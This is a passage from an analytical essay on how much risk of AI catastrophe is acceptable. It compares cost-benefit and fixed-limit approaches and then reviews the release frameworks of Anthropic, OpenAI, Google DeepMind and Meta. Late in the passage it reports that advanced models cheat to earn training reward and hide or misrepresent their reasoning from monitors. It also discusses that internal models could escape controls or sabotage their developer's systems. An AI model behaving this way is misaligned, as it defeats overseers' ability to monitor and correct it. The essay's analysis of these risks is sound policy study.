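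Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. It leaves out future generations and averages over people whose interests differ, such as a dying patient who gains from an early launch and a healthy child who could safely wait for decades. He also notes that x could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Then a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people would satisfy the inequality as long as the rest lived for 1,400 years. Few people would accept that, so a rise in average life expectancy can't be enough to justify a launch.

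Bostrom's paper has angered some people who worry about extinction. Haggstrom calls it an argument for speeding up AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That fairly describes what Bostrom recommends before the finished system exists, but it omits the pause he recommends afterwards.

### Future generations

The mathematician Timothy Gowers makes a simple case for preventing extinction in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), arguing that if researchers could lower its probability by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. That figure counts only people alive now. Longtermists, who hold that the welfare of people in the distant future matters about as much as anyone's, would count many more.

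Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) suggests that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years. If each lived for a century, that would be 10¹⁶ lives, and Gowers's reduction would save ten trillion of them. If extinction would cost 10¹⁶ lives at $13 million each, the example release's $25 billion benefit would justify a risk of only about 1 in 5 trillion. In Bostrom's surgery argument, giving 8 billion people another 1,360 years each adds about 11 trillion years of life, which would offset only a 1 in 90,000 chance of losing the 10¹⁸ years that future people might live.

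But counting future people can also raise the acceptable risk. In Jones's model with γ = 2, discounting the future much less lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%, and that risk approaches zero as discounting disappears. If AI also halves death rates, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too. Part of that rise comes from faster population growth. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

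These high figures depend on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If society could get the same medical advances from a safer system a century later, future generations would lose very little by waiting. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) made this argument and calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. His 2026 paper recommends much shorter delays because people alive now cannot wait that long.

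### Safety limits extended to extinction

The Dutch and British limits on societal risk contain formulas, so anyone can put the world's population into them. Under the Dutch rule, 8 billion deaths make n equal to 800 million:

> Dutch limit = 10⁻⁵ ÷ (8 × 10⁸)² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year
>
> British limit, extended = 0.01 ÷ (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁻¹² a year

The British limit would allow human extinction once every 800 billion years on average, which is nearly 60 times the age of the universe. The Dutch limit is about 80 billion times stricter. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that natural disasters such as asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity's future in the next hundred years, or about 1 in a million per year.

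Neither limit is meaningful as a target for a developer to prove, because the chance of a mistake in the analysis would be far larger than either number. The regulators also chose their slopes for accidents at industrial sites, and had no reason to ask whether the same slopes made sense for a disaster millions of times larger. But someone who believes the risk from an AI system is 1%, or even 0.001%, doesn't need to know which limit is right, because at that level of risk the system fails both.

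The British limit on individual risk provides a less speculative figure. An event that kills everyone adds the same amount to each person's chance of death, so the upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public is also a limit on the yearly chance of extinction. Over the average person's remaining 40 years, this adds up to about 0.4%. Jones's limits for faster growth alone, 1.9% and 4.9%, are only about 5 and 12 times as high. Most of the gap between the two methods therefore comes from regulators' extra strictness about accidents with many deaths, and from extending that strictness far beyond the accidents they had in mind.

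### Russell's limit for AI

Russell proposed a limit for AI itself in an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. He took 1 in 10 million a year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, and concluded that the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

That is 800 to 8,000 times looser than the extended British limit. Russell doesn't explain why the limit for extinction should be only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, when extinction would kill far more people. His figure is best read as a judgement that extinction must be much less likely than the worst accidents society already regulates.

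Russell's estimates of how far AI exceeds the limit vary. He told Whitworth that today's systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. A few months later he said the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). His comparisons are confusing partly because they set a yearly limit against other people's estimates of the total risk, such as the 25% chance of catastrophic harm from AI given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

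An estimate with a time period allows a fairer comparison. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though Franzen worries more about people using AI to hurt one another. Hubinger's estimate is about 1% a year, or between 1 million and 10 million times Russell's limit. Even if it were 1,000 times too high, the risk would still be at least 1,000 times the limit.

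Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. In September 2026, he said that slowing down is not enough and that developers should have to meet conditions before release, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines already do (NDTV, *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*). The comparison with aeroplanes supports having a risk limit better than it supports the number chosen, because aviation regulators can check a strict limit against millions of flights, while nobody can observe repeated launches of a superintelligent system.

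### Compton and the atmosphere

Scientists have previously gone ahead with a project that some of them feared might destroy the world. In 1942, physicists working on the American atomic bomb considered whether an explosion could start a nuclear reaction in the nitrogen in the air and burn up the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, described the episode to the novelist Pearl Buck, who published an account in 1959. In her version, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but the calculations put it slightly lower. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945.

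About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the Second World War caused on an average day. Someone who counted only living people could have justified the risk if the bomb was likely to shorten the war by even a day. Compton took a different view in his memoir, writing that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

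The episode is poor evidence that the project had a numerical limit. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, later insisted that the calculations had shown the reaction to be impossible, not just unlikely. In a 1946 technical report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller found that such a reaction would always lose more energy than it produced, but they recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental data. Compton's figure of three in a million may have been only a way of saying that the danger was very small.

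### The collider reviews and Kent's criticism

Physicists faced a similar question before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000. Some people feared it might create "strangelets", a hypothetical form of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger in 1999. They argued that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions in space for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars, and used this to calculate an upper bound on the risk.

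Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, replied in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) that the bounds were much less reassuring than they looked. One group's main bound was 2 in 100 million, which allowed 120 expected deaths in a world of about 6 billion people. The other group's most cautious bound allowed 60,000 expected deaths. Kent compared these figures with the rules for protecting people from radiation, and argued that a consistent policy would require a risk of catastrophe no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if future generations' lives were given no weight.

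The figures were upper bounds rather than estimates, and the true risk may well have been zero. Kent acknowledged that one of the groups also had theoretical reasons to rule out a catastrophe. But he objected that physicists had presented the bounds as enough on their own, calling the risk acceptable because the number was small, without considering the expected number of deaths.

CERN, the European physics laboratory, again relied on evidence from cosmic rays when it reviewed the safety of its larger collider in 2008. CERN said that cosmic rays striking Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 such experiments, and Earth has survived them. AI developers can't point to a comparable record of survival, because superintelligent computers don't occur in nature.

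### Why the answers differ so much

When the figures stand side by side, cost-benefit results appear near both ends of the range:

| Basis | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1,400-year lives, no gain from waiting | 97%, once |
| Jones, γ = 2, faster growth and longer lives | 29%, once |
| Jones, γ = 2, faster growth only | 4.9%, once |
| British limit on individual risk | 1 in 10,000 a year |
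| Compton, as Buck reported | 3 in a million, once |
| Example release, living people only | 1 in 4 million, in the first year |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion a year |
| British societal limit, extended | 1 in 800 billion a year |
| Example release, with 10¹⁶ future lives | 1 in 5 trillion, in the first year |
| Kent | 1 in a million billion a year |
| Dutch nuclear limit, extended | about 10⁻²³ a year |

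The size of the benefit explains most of the differences among the cost-benefit results. The example release is worth about $3 for each person on Earth, while Jones and Bostrom assume that AI would transform everyone's life, so a developer can't apply their figures to a single model. If a hundred releases together brought all the benefits in Jones's growth-only case, each could carry a risk of only about 0.05%. The number of lives at stake matters even more. Counting future generations lowers the limit for the example release by a factor of more than a million, to below the British limit.

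Fixed limits don't rise with the benefits. Their baseline is also zero risk, while Bostrom compares the risk with the near certainty that everyone now alive will die anyway.

Supporters of cost-benefit analysis can argue that a limit like Russell's would itself lead to many deaths. Suppose a system starts with a 20% chance of killing everyone and safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year. Reaching 1 in 100 million would take 160 years, and everyone alive today would be dead by then. If research halved the risk every year, it would still take 24 years, during which nearly half of the present population would die at the rate Bostrom assumes. Anyone who defends the limit has to accept whichever of these deaths AI could have prevented.

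Supporters of a limit can reply that nobody has shown that AI will let people live for 1,400 years, and that a developer required to prove its system is safe should also have to prove the benefits it uses to justify the risk. They can add that the high figures leave out future generations, and that ordinary medical AI might provide much of the benefit with far less risk.

They also object to the comparison with surgery. A patient with heart disease can refuse an operation, but a developer that launched a superintelligent system would decide for 8 billion people, including healthy young people who, on Bostrom's figures, would often benefit from a longer wait. Russell asks what gives developers the right to risk human extinction without asking everyone else. Bostrom could answer that a government that bans the technology also decides for everyone, including patients who would take the risk.

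## What rules do AI companies use, and how have they applied them?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have published rules for releasing dangerous models, but none sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. OpenAI and Google DeepMind state their limits in words. Anthropic did too until February 2026, when it switched mainly to weighing benefits against risks. Meta combines the two approaches. Each company judges whether its own models pass.

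### Anthropic's change from a required halt to a weighing

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was an acceptable-risk rule that used capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk. The company promised to pause training if a model was about to become more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of the policy's versions, which shows how the rule loosened:

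| Version | Main change |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a general case that a model is far enough from a threshold, and dropped a numerical safety margin |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Stopped requiring its ASL-3 security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders |
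| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaced the promise to halt with risk reports, public goals and recommendations for the whole industry |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for AI systems that automate AI research |

With some of these changes, Anthropic admitted that the old rule didn't work. The first policy required a "6x" margin, meaning that a model scaled up sixfold would still fall below the threshold. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had not designed one set of its tests to establish this margin, and that its methods could not predict the margin with confidence.

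The May 2025 change is harder to judge. Anthropic made it eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model deployed under the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic argued that someone who wanted help with a biological weapon was more likely to trick the model into answering than to steal it with an insider's help. That is plausible, but when a company edits its safety standard days before having to meet it, outsiders have little reason to treat the standard as fixed.

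By early 2026 the thresholds had become hard to apply. On 10 February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole system with version 3.0 of its policy.

In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to ensure that, from the point of view of the whole world, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs", which is the basic test of cost-benefit analysis. Anthropic says the old policy committed it to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, but a footnote in the October 2024 version already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones.

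Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks all developers should do. Its recommendations for the industry still look like limits. For example, a developer whose model could help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon should argue convincingly that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it will aim for these standards but cannot promise to follow them if other developers do not.

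A binding limit survives in an appendix, but only for two situations:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good.

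The appendix requires no delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably when the total risk is highest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to pausing in them.

These limits also depend on what counts as "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. For example, if training normally becomes nine times as effective each year, at the doubled pace it would become 81 times (9 × 9) as effective.

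The July revision settled a doubtful case, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress run out, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic now says this would not cross the threshold, because the pace might never accelerate. The reasoning is fair, but the change also means that the binding limits start to apply later.

### Risk reports and who approves them

Anthropic weighs the risks of its models against their benefits in a risk report, which it publishes every three to six months. The company assesses each type of danger with safeguards in place, then the overall risk, and states whether the benefits justify that risk. The report covers all the models Anthropic has released and any internal model that poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models.

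The policy doesn't specify how to weigh benefits against risks. Anthropic doesn't have to give a probability, put a value on lives, calculate a break-even point or compare full release with a restricted one. It could therefore conclude in a report that the benefits exceed the risks without giving outsiders any figure to dispute. However, the policy does require Anthropic to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

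Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the decision. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. But if marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the report.

In that case Anthropic must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and say how much the comparison influenced the decision. It must describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, and set out the benefits of continuing, which can include its own ability to do safety research and influence policy. Counting that ability as a benefit is risky, because a company that believes the world needs it at the frontier can use this benefit to justify almost any release.

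The extra approval is a useful check because the trustees don't profit from a release. But the policy has no test for when marginal risk plays a major role, and the Responsible Scaling Officer also decides how to interpret the policy. The people making the decision may therefore also determine whether it needs the trustees' approval.

Outside review is weaker still. Anthropic must arrange a review when the trust asks for one, or when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that the public can't assess the risk. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, so they may publish after the model is in use. Anthropic says it wants to move towards completing the review before the board and trust consider a report.

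### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI's rule is a limit in form. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. Each has two capability thresholds:

- A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.
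- A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, such as helping an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous biological weapon. It needs sufficient safeguards during development as well, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified what those safeguards are.

At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. It reads one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI's leaders may reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

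OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the framework, promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The framework lists kinds of claims a developer could make, such as that attackers cannot get past the model's refusals or that staff will catch misuse in time. But it doesn't specify how small the remaining risk must be. An attack that killed 100,000 people, as in the example release, would clearly be severe harm. One committee could accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an attack as sufficiently small while another rejected it as far too large, and both would be following the text.

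Benefits play only a small part in this rule. OpenAI says the advisory group will try to recommend measures that are targeted and disrupt OpenAI's work as little as possible, so the choice of safeguard can depend on how much disruption it would cause. The text does not allow a more useful model to carry more risk. In that respect OpenAI's rule is further from cost-benefit analysis than Anthropic's, although a committee could still weigh benefits privately when deciding what "sufficiently" means.

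### OpenAI's changes in late 2026

In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical threshold, but GPT-6 Astra reached one before the update was done. On 19 August 2026 eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was preparing another version. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* put it more mildly, saying that OpenAI was looking to "evolve" the framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November.

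OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September and released it two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions. The designation did have consequences, since OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra in August until it met stricter security controls. But the 2025 framework contained no Critical standard to compare those controls with. If OpenAI wrote the standard during the pause, it did so for a model it had already built and wanted to release.

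OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes checks at three stages. Researchers first keep a new model in an isolated environment. Before and during use inside the company, staff test whether it behaves as intended and monitor it closely. At public release, OpenAI adds protections against misuse and misbehaviour on a large scale. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the process includes safety cases.

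Reviews at every stage are a clear improvement on a rule that applied mainly at release, because a model can do damage during testing, as the Hugging Face breach showed. They also give the company several chances to stop before it has promised the product to customers. However, an outsider still can't tell how much risk would make a model fail. (A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers its legal duties in California and the European Union.)

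### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. If a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, and a governance body must find it adequate before general release. The third version, from September 2025, extended this process to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. It also added a level for harmful manipulation, a danger that OpenAI had removed from its own framework five months earlier.

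The strictness of Google's limit therefore depends on what the governance body considers adequate. In the second version, from February 2025, Google also warned that its use of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic made a similar reservation much more prominent in its 2026 change.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, starts from possible catastrophes instead of a model's abilities. Under it, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of these catastrophes, and would not release a model that would significantly help someone bring one about. Meta also said it considered both benefits and risks when deciding how to develop and deploy AI. By April 2026, when it launched its Muse Spark model, Meta was using an updated version called the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it said set thresholds for deployment.

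None of these texts gives a definite answer for the example release:

| Company | Type of rule | Would the example release pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mainly weighing, with limits in two competitive situations | Probably, if the company trusted the estimates |
| OpenAI | Limit without a number | Depends on the meaning of "sufficiently minimize" |
| Google DeepMind | Limit without a number | Depends on whether the governance body accepts the safety case |
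| Meta | Limit on the danger a model adds, with benefits also considered | Depends on whether the help it gives attackers is "significant" |

### An assessment of twelve frameworks

The lack of numbers is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, assesses the frameworks that twelve companies published after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Its 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for decisions.

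The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 52% if it copied the best existing practice for every criterion. Companies could therefore improve a lot by learning from one another, but they would still fall well short of the standard.

Nearly all the frameworks had the same serious gaps. They set no numerical limit on risk, did not specify capability levels at which development must pause, and had no systematic way to look for unknown dangers. These gaps matter most for a strict limit on risk, which a regulator could not enforce using documents that don't define how much risk is too much.

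The scores measure written policies, not behaviour, so a company that acts carefully but publishes little is rated poorly. They also reflect a view about which method is right. Campos and Papadatos, who proposed that developers should pause when they cannot keep risk below a limit, helped write the assessment. A company that openly preferred to weigh costs against benefits would lose points for having no risk limit, even if it weighed them well. The assessment came out before version 3 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's score is for a policy it has since replaced.

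### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk, the risk a model adds, is often the right thing to measure when a harm would exist without the model. If every library holds a book with a recipe for a poison, a model that repeats the recipe adds little danger. Blocking the answer would inconvenience chemistry students and do little to stop a poisoner. A developer that attributed every poisoning to its model would overstate the harm the model causes.

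The result depends on the baseline, which is the world the developer compares the release with. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack would be 1.6% once a new model is available:

| Baseline | Chance of attack in the baseline | Risk the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that existed in 2021 | 0.5% | 1.1 percentage points |
| Models already on the market | 1.5% | 0.1 percentage points |
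| The market after a rival's similar release next month | 1.6% | Almost none |

All three answers are correct. The first shows how dangerous AI has become since 2021, and the second shows what this release would change today. The third is useful only if the rival will release its model whatever the developer does.

OpenAI uses more than one baseline in the same document. For its High threshold for biological weapons, it compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, so the threshold does not change as the tools on the market become more dangerous. But when its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the threshold. Anthropic gives 2023 as an example of a baseline year in its threshold for novel biological weapons, but its risk reports can take current competitors into account.

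Comparing a model with what existed in a fixed year, such as 2021, is the better way to decide when it has become dangerous, because no developer can change that baseline, but a comparison with what is on the market today better predicts what releasing it would do.

Comparing a release with a rival's *expected* release creates a further problem. Suppose two developers have finished equally capable models. The first model released would add one percentage point to the chance of the attack, and the second would add nothing. Each developer expects the other to release, so each calculates that its own model adds no risk. Both release, and neither takes responsibility for the one-point increase, which would not have happened if both had waited.

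### Ten releases that each add a little

Total risk can rise even when companies honestly estimate how much each release adds to the risk from models already on the market. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people starts at 0.1%, and ten releases each add 0.1 percentage points. A rule that accepts any release adding no more than 0.1 points would allow all ten, bringing the yearly chance to 1.1%. A rule that limits the total to 0.5% would allow only the first four.

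| Release | Total chance after release | Rule on the added risk | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.2% | Accept | Accept |
| 4th | 0.5% | Accept | Accept |
| 5th | 0.6% | Accept | Reject |
| 10th | 1.1% | Accept | Reject |

Under the first rule, all ten models go on sale and the attack becomes 11 times as likely. Expected deaths rise from 100 to 1,100 a year, although no developer adds more than 100.

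The problem is easy to miss if a company reports each increase as a proportion of the existing risk. The first release doubles the risk, from 0.1% to 0.2%, while the tenth raises it by 10%, from 1.0% to 1.1%. The tenth therefore looks far safer, even though both add the same number of expected deaths.

Cost-benefit analysis handles this case better than the rule on added risk. If a life is valued at $13 million, each release adds $1.3 billion a year in expected harm. The analysis would approve a model that added $25 billion in benefits, but not a tenth model worth only $1 billion more than the ninth. It works only if the analyst measures benefits and risks against the same baseline, because a developer that counts the full benefits of its model but only the added risk will approve almost any model.

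Total risk can also rise without any new model if companies weaken their safeguards in response to one another. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

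This reasoning is partly sound, because if an attacker can already use a rival's poorly protected model, making OpenAI's slightly easier to misuse may change very little. Suppose the rival's filters fail 10% of the time and OpenAI's fail 1%. OpenAI could then let its own rate rise to 9% and still be more protective than the rival. If a second rival entered with filters that failed 20% of the time, OpenAI could by the same argument let its rate rise to 19%.

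OpenAI's conditions would slow such a decline but might not stop it. Because OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, it would also have to raise its standards again if the rival improved. The condition on overall risk is weaker, because OpenAI could judge each step too small to matter, as in the ten releases. A cap on the combined risk from all developers would prevent that, but no company can enforce one on its competitors.

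### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic defends its new policy by arguing that a careful developer may make the world more dangerous by stopping if careless developers carry on. The careless developers would then set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

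A calculation shows what the argument needs. Suppose one careful developer adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and its careless rivals together add 0.5, for a total of 0.7. If the careful developer stops, its 0.2 points disappear. But its rivals gain customers and staff, and they no longer benefit from its safety research:

| Effect of stopping on the rivals' risk | Total risk | Is stopping safer? |
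|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.5 points | Yes |
| Rises by 0.1 points | 0.6 points | Yes |
| Rises by 0.3 points | 0.8 points | No |

When one company stops alone, total risk rises only if its rivals' risk increases by more than its own falls. That could happen if the companies are in a close race and the others use the careful company's research. It is less likely if the rivals are short of computing power and can't quickly take over its customers, or if its advances were making them hurry.

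Every developer also has an interest in believing that it is more careful than its rivals, which is difficult to check even for the companies themselves. In an essay of 30 November, described in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI said it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Yet OpenAI's own exception and Anthropic's argument both rely on judgments that rivals are less careful.

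The autumn of 2026 provides a little evidence of how a pause affects an AI developer. OpenAI said it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and that this did real harm to its competitive position, but it was releasing new models again by mid-November. A pause of some weeks evidently does not force a leading developer out of the race. We can infer much less about a halt lasting years, which a strict limit might require.

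The argument supports staying at the frontier, but it does not justify dropping any particular safeguard. A developer can often keep a filter or limit a dangerous ability at little commercial cost and still have the money and influence it wants for safety work. Anthropic accepts this in part, since it promises to maintain its existing protections against biological misuse regardless of what other companies do.

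### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's best-known decision under the new policy went beyond what the policy required. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company decided not to offer the model to the general public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to large technology companies, the Linux Foundation and about 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

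Giving defenders the model first fits cost-benefit analysis well. The flaws could be used for attack or defence, and early access for defenders kept much of the benefit while removing most of the danger from unvetted users. Project Glasswing also resembles the release to vetted organisations that a strict ceiling would allow for the example model, although Anthropic published no estimate showing that the remaining risk was below a particular limit.

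Anthropic wrote in the model's safety document that its decision, the most cautious release decision it had made up to then, did not come from a requirement of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's table of dangerous capabilities has no entry for cyberattacks, and readers could not have predicted the decision from the policy's rules.

Anthropic also judged that the risk of harmful actions by the model itself was very low, but higher than for its earlier models. Each successor could receive the same judgement, and after ten of them, "very low" might describe a much higher risk than it does now. A series of verbal judgements therefore needs a fixed point of comparison.

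The case is good evidence that a developer will give up sales when a danger is concrete and a narrower release is available. Developers can demonstrate a software flaw, and the companies that own the software can fix it. The case is weak evidence of what the same company would do about a danger that nobody can demonstrate and that restricting customers would not remove, such as a model acting against its developer's wishes.

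### The dispute over unreleased models

That danger was central to a dispute that became public in November. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Her article was based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

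The employees' concerns were partly technical. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning that models write before acting. According to Mills's sources, some of the most advanced models now hide or misrepresent their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, a good safety test result is weaker evidence than it used to be, whether the company uses it to show that risk is below a limit or to estimate expected harm.

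Several employees also said they feared that executives would put profits before safety. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a journalist, so the article can't show how many of their colleagues agree. But neither company denied in its published reply that the debate was taking place. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow down releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

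The replies did not amount to a general halt. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian news article, reports that OpenAI released two GPT-6.2 models a week before the dispute became public, and that these models differ from the unreleased systems under discussion.

One proposal was to keep future frontier models inside the companies. That would prevent misuse by customers, but a model could still escape its controls, be stolen, or sabotage the systems its developer was building. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

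Companies' written rules cover internal use unevenly. If a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, the company requires safeguards against the model misbehaving before large-scale internal use. For models that reach its thresholds for biological weapons or self-improvement, it requires only security controls at that stage. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. People outside the company may therefore first hear of such a model after Anthropic has used it for a month or more.

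A model can still provide some benefits if it is kept internal. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old, and Exame reports that the communities behind the proof-checking software Lean said they had verified it formally. Others can use the proof without access to the model. If developers can publish results or sell narrow services based on an internal model, full release adds only part of the model's total value, so it justifies less risk than that total value would. The drawback is that the developer then chooses which problems the model works on and who gets the results.

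OpenAI's essay of 30 November proposed shared capability thresholds, so that a cautious company would not fall behind. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before its models could pass each threshold. As the most promising basis for the thresholds, used alongside other tests, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

> Perplexity = e^(−average logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next word or part of a word)

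A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and OpenAI treats it as its closest approximation to a model's intelligence.

Companies could agree on a perplexity threshold before they train a model, which would make the rule harder to bend afterwards. They would have to use the same text and the same units, since a model that divides words into smaller pieces gets a different score. But a model that predicts text well is not necessarily dangerous, and OpenAI has not said what risk a given perplexity represents. OpenAI proposed that the first threshold should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models, the ability that employees told Mills they were losing.

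## Who may set the acceptable level of risk, and what does the law require?

The shared thresholds that OpenAI proposed in November would help a cautious company keep up with its rivals, but AI companies would still decide how much danger everyone else must accept. There is a good case for giving that decision to public authorities, but so far the main laws in Europe and the United States leave most of it to developers. European law requires some risks to be "acceptable" without giving a number, and California requires large developers to publish their own rules.

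### The case for a public limit

Norway's petroleum regulations require each oil company to write its own risk acceptance criteria for major accidents, on the principle that the operator is responsible for finding and controlling hazards. In *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) examined this practice using expected utility theory, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. They concluded that criteria written by the industry would not generally serve society as a whole. They argued that if a country uses such criteria at all, the authorities should write them, as they do in the UK.

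In the example release, the developer profits as long as the chance of the attack is below 5%, but society loses once that chance exceeds 1.9%. A developer that chooses its own limit therefore has no financial reason to set it below 5%.

Setting a limit also raises questions that technical skill can't answer. Koessler and colleagues list several, including how much to value a human life, how much weight to give future generations, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Being able to estimate the chance of an attack doesn't make someone better qualified than anyone else to say whether that chance is worth taking. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already answer these questions implicitly whenever they release a model. They conclude that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to set limits, and that companies should do so only until regulators take over.

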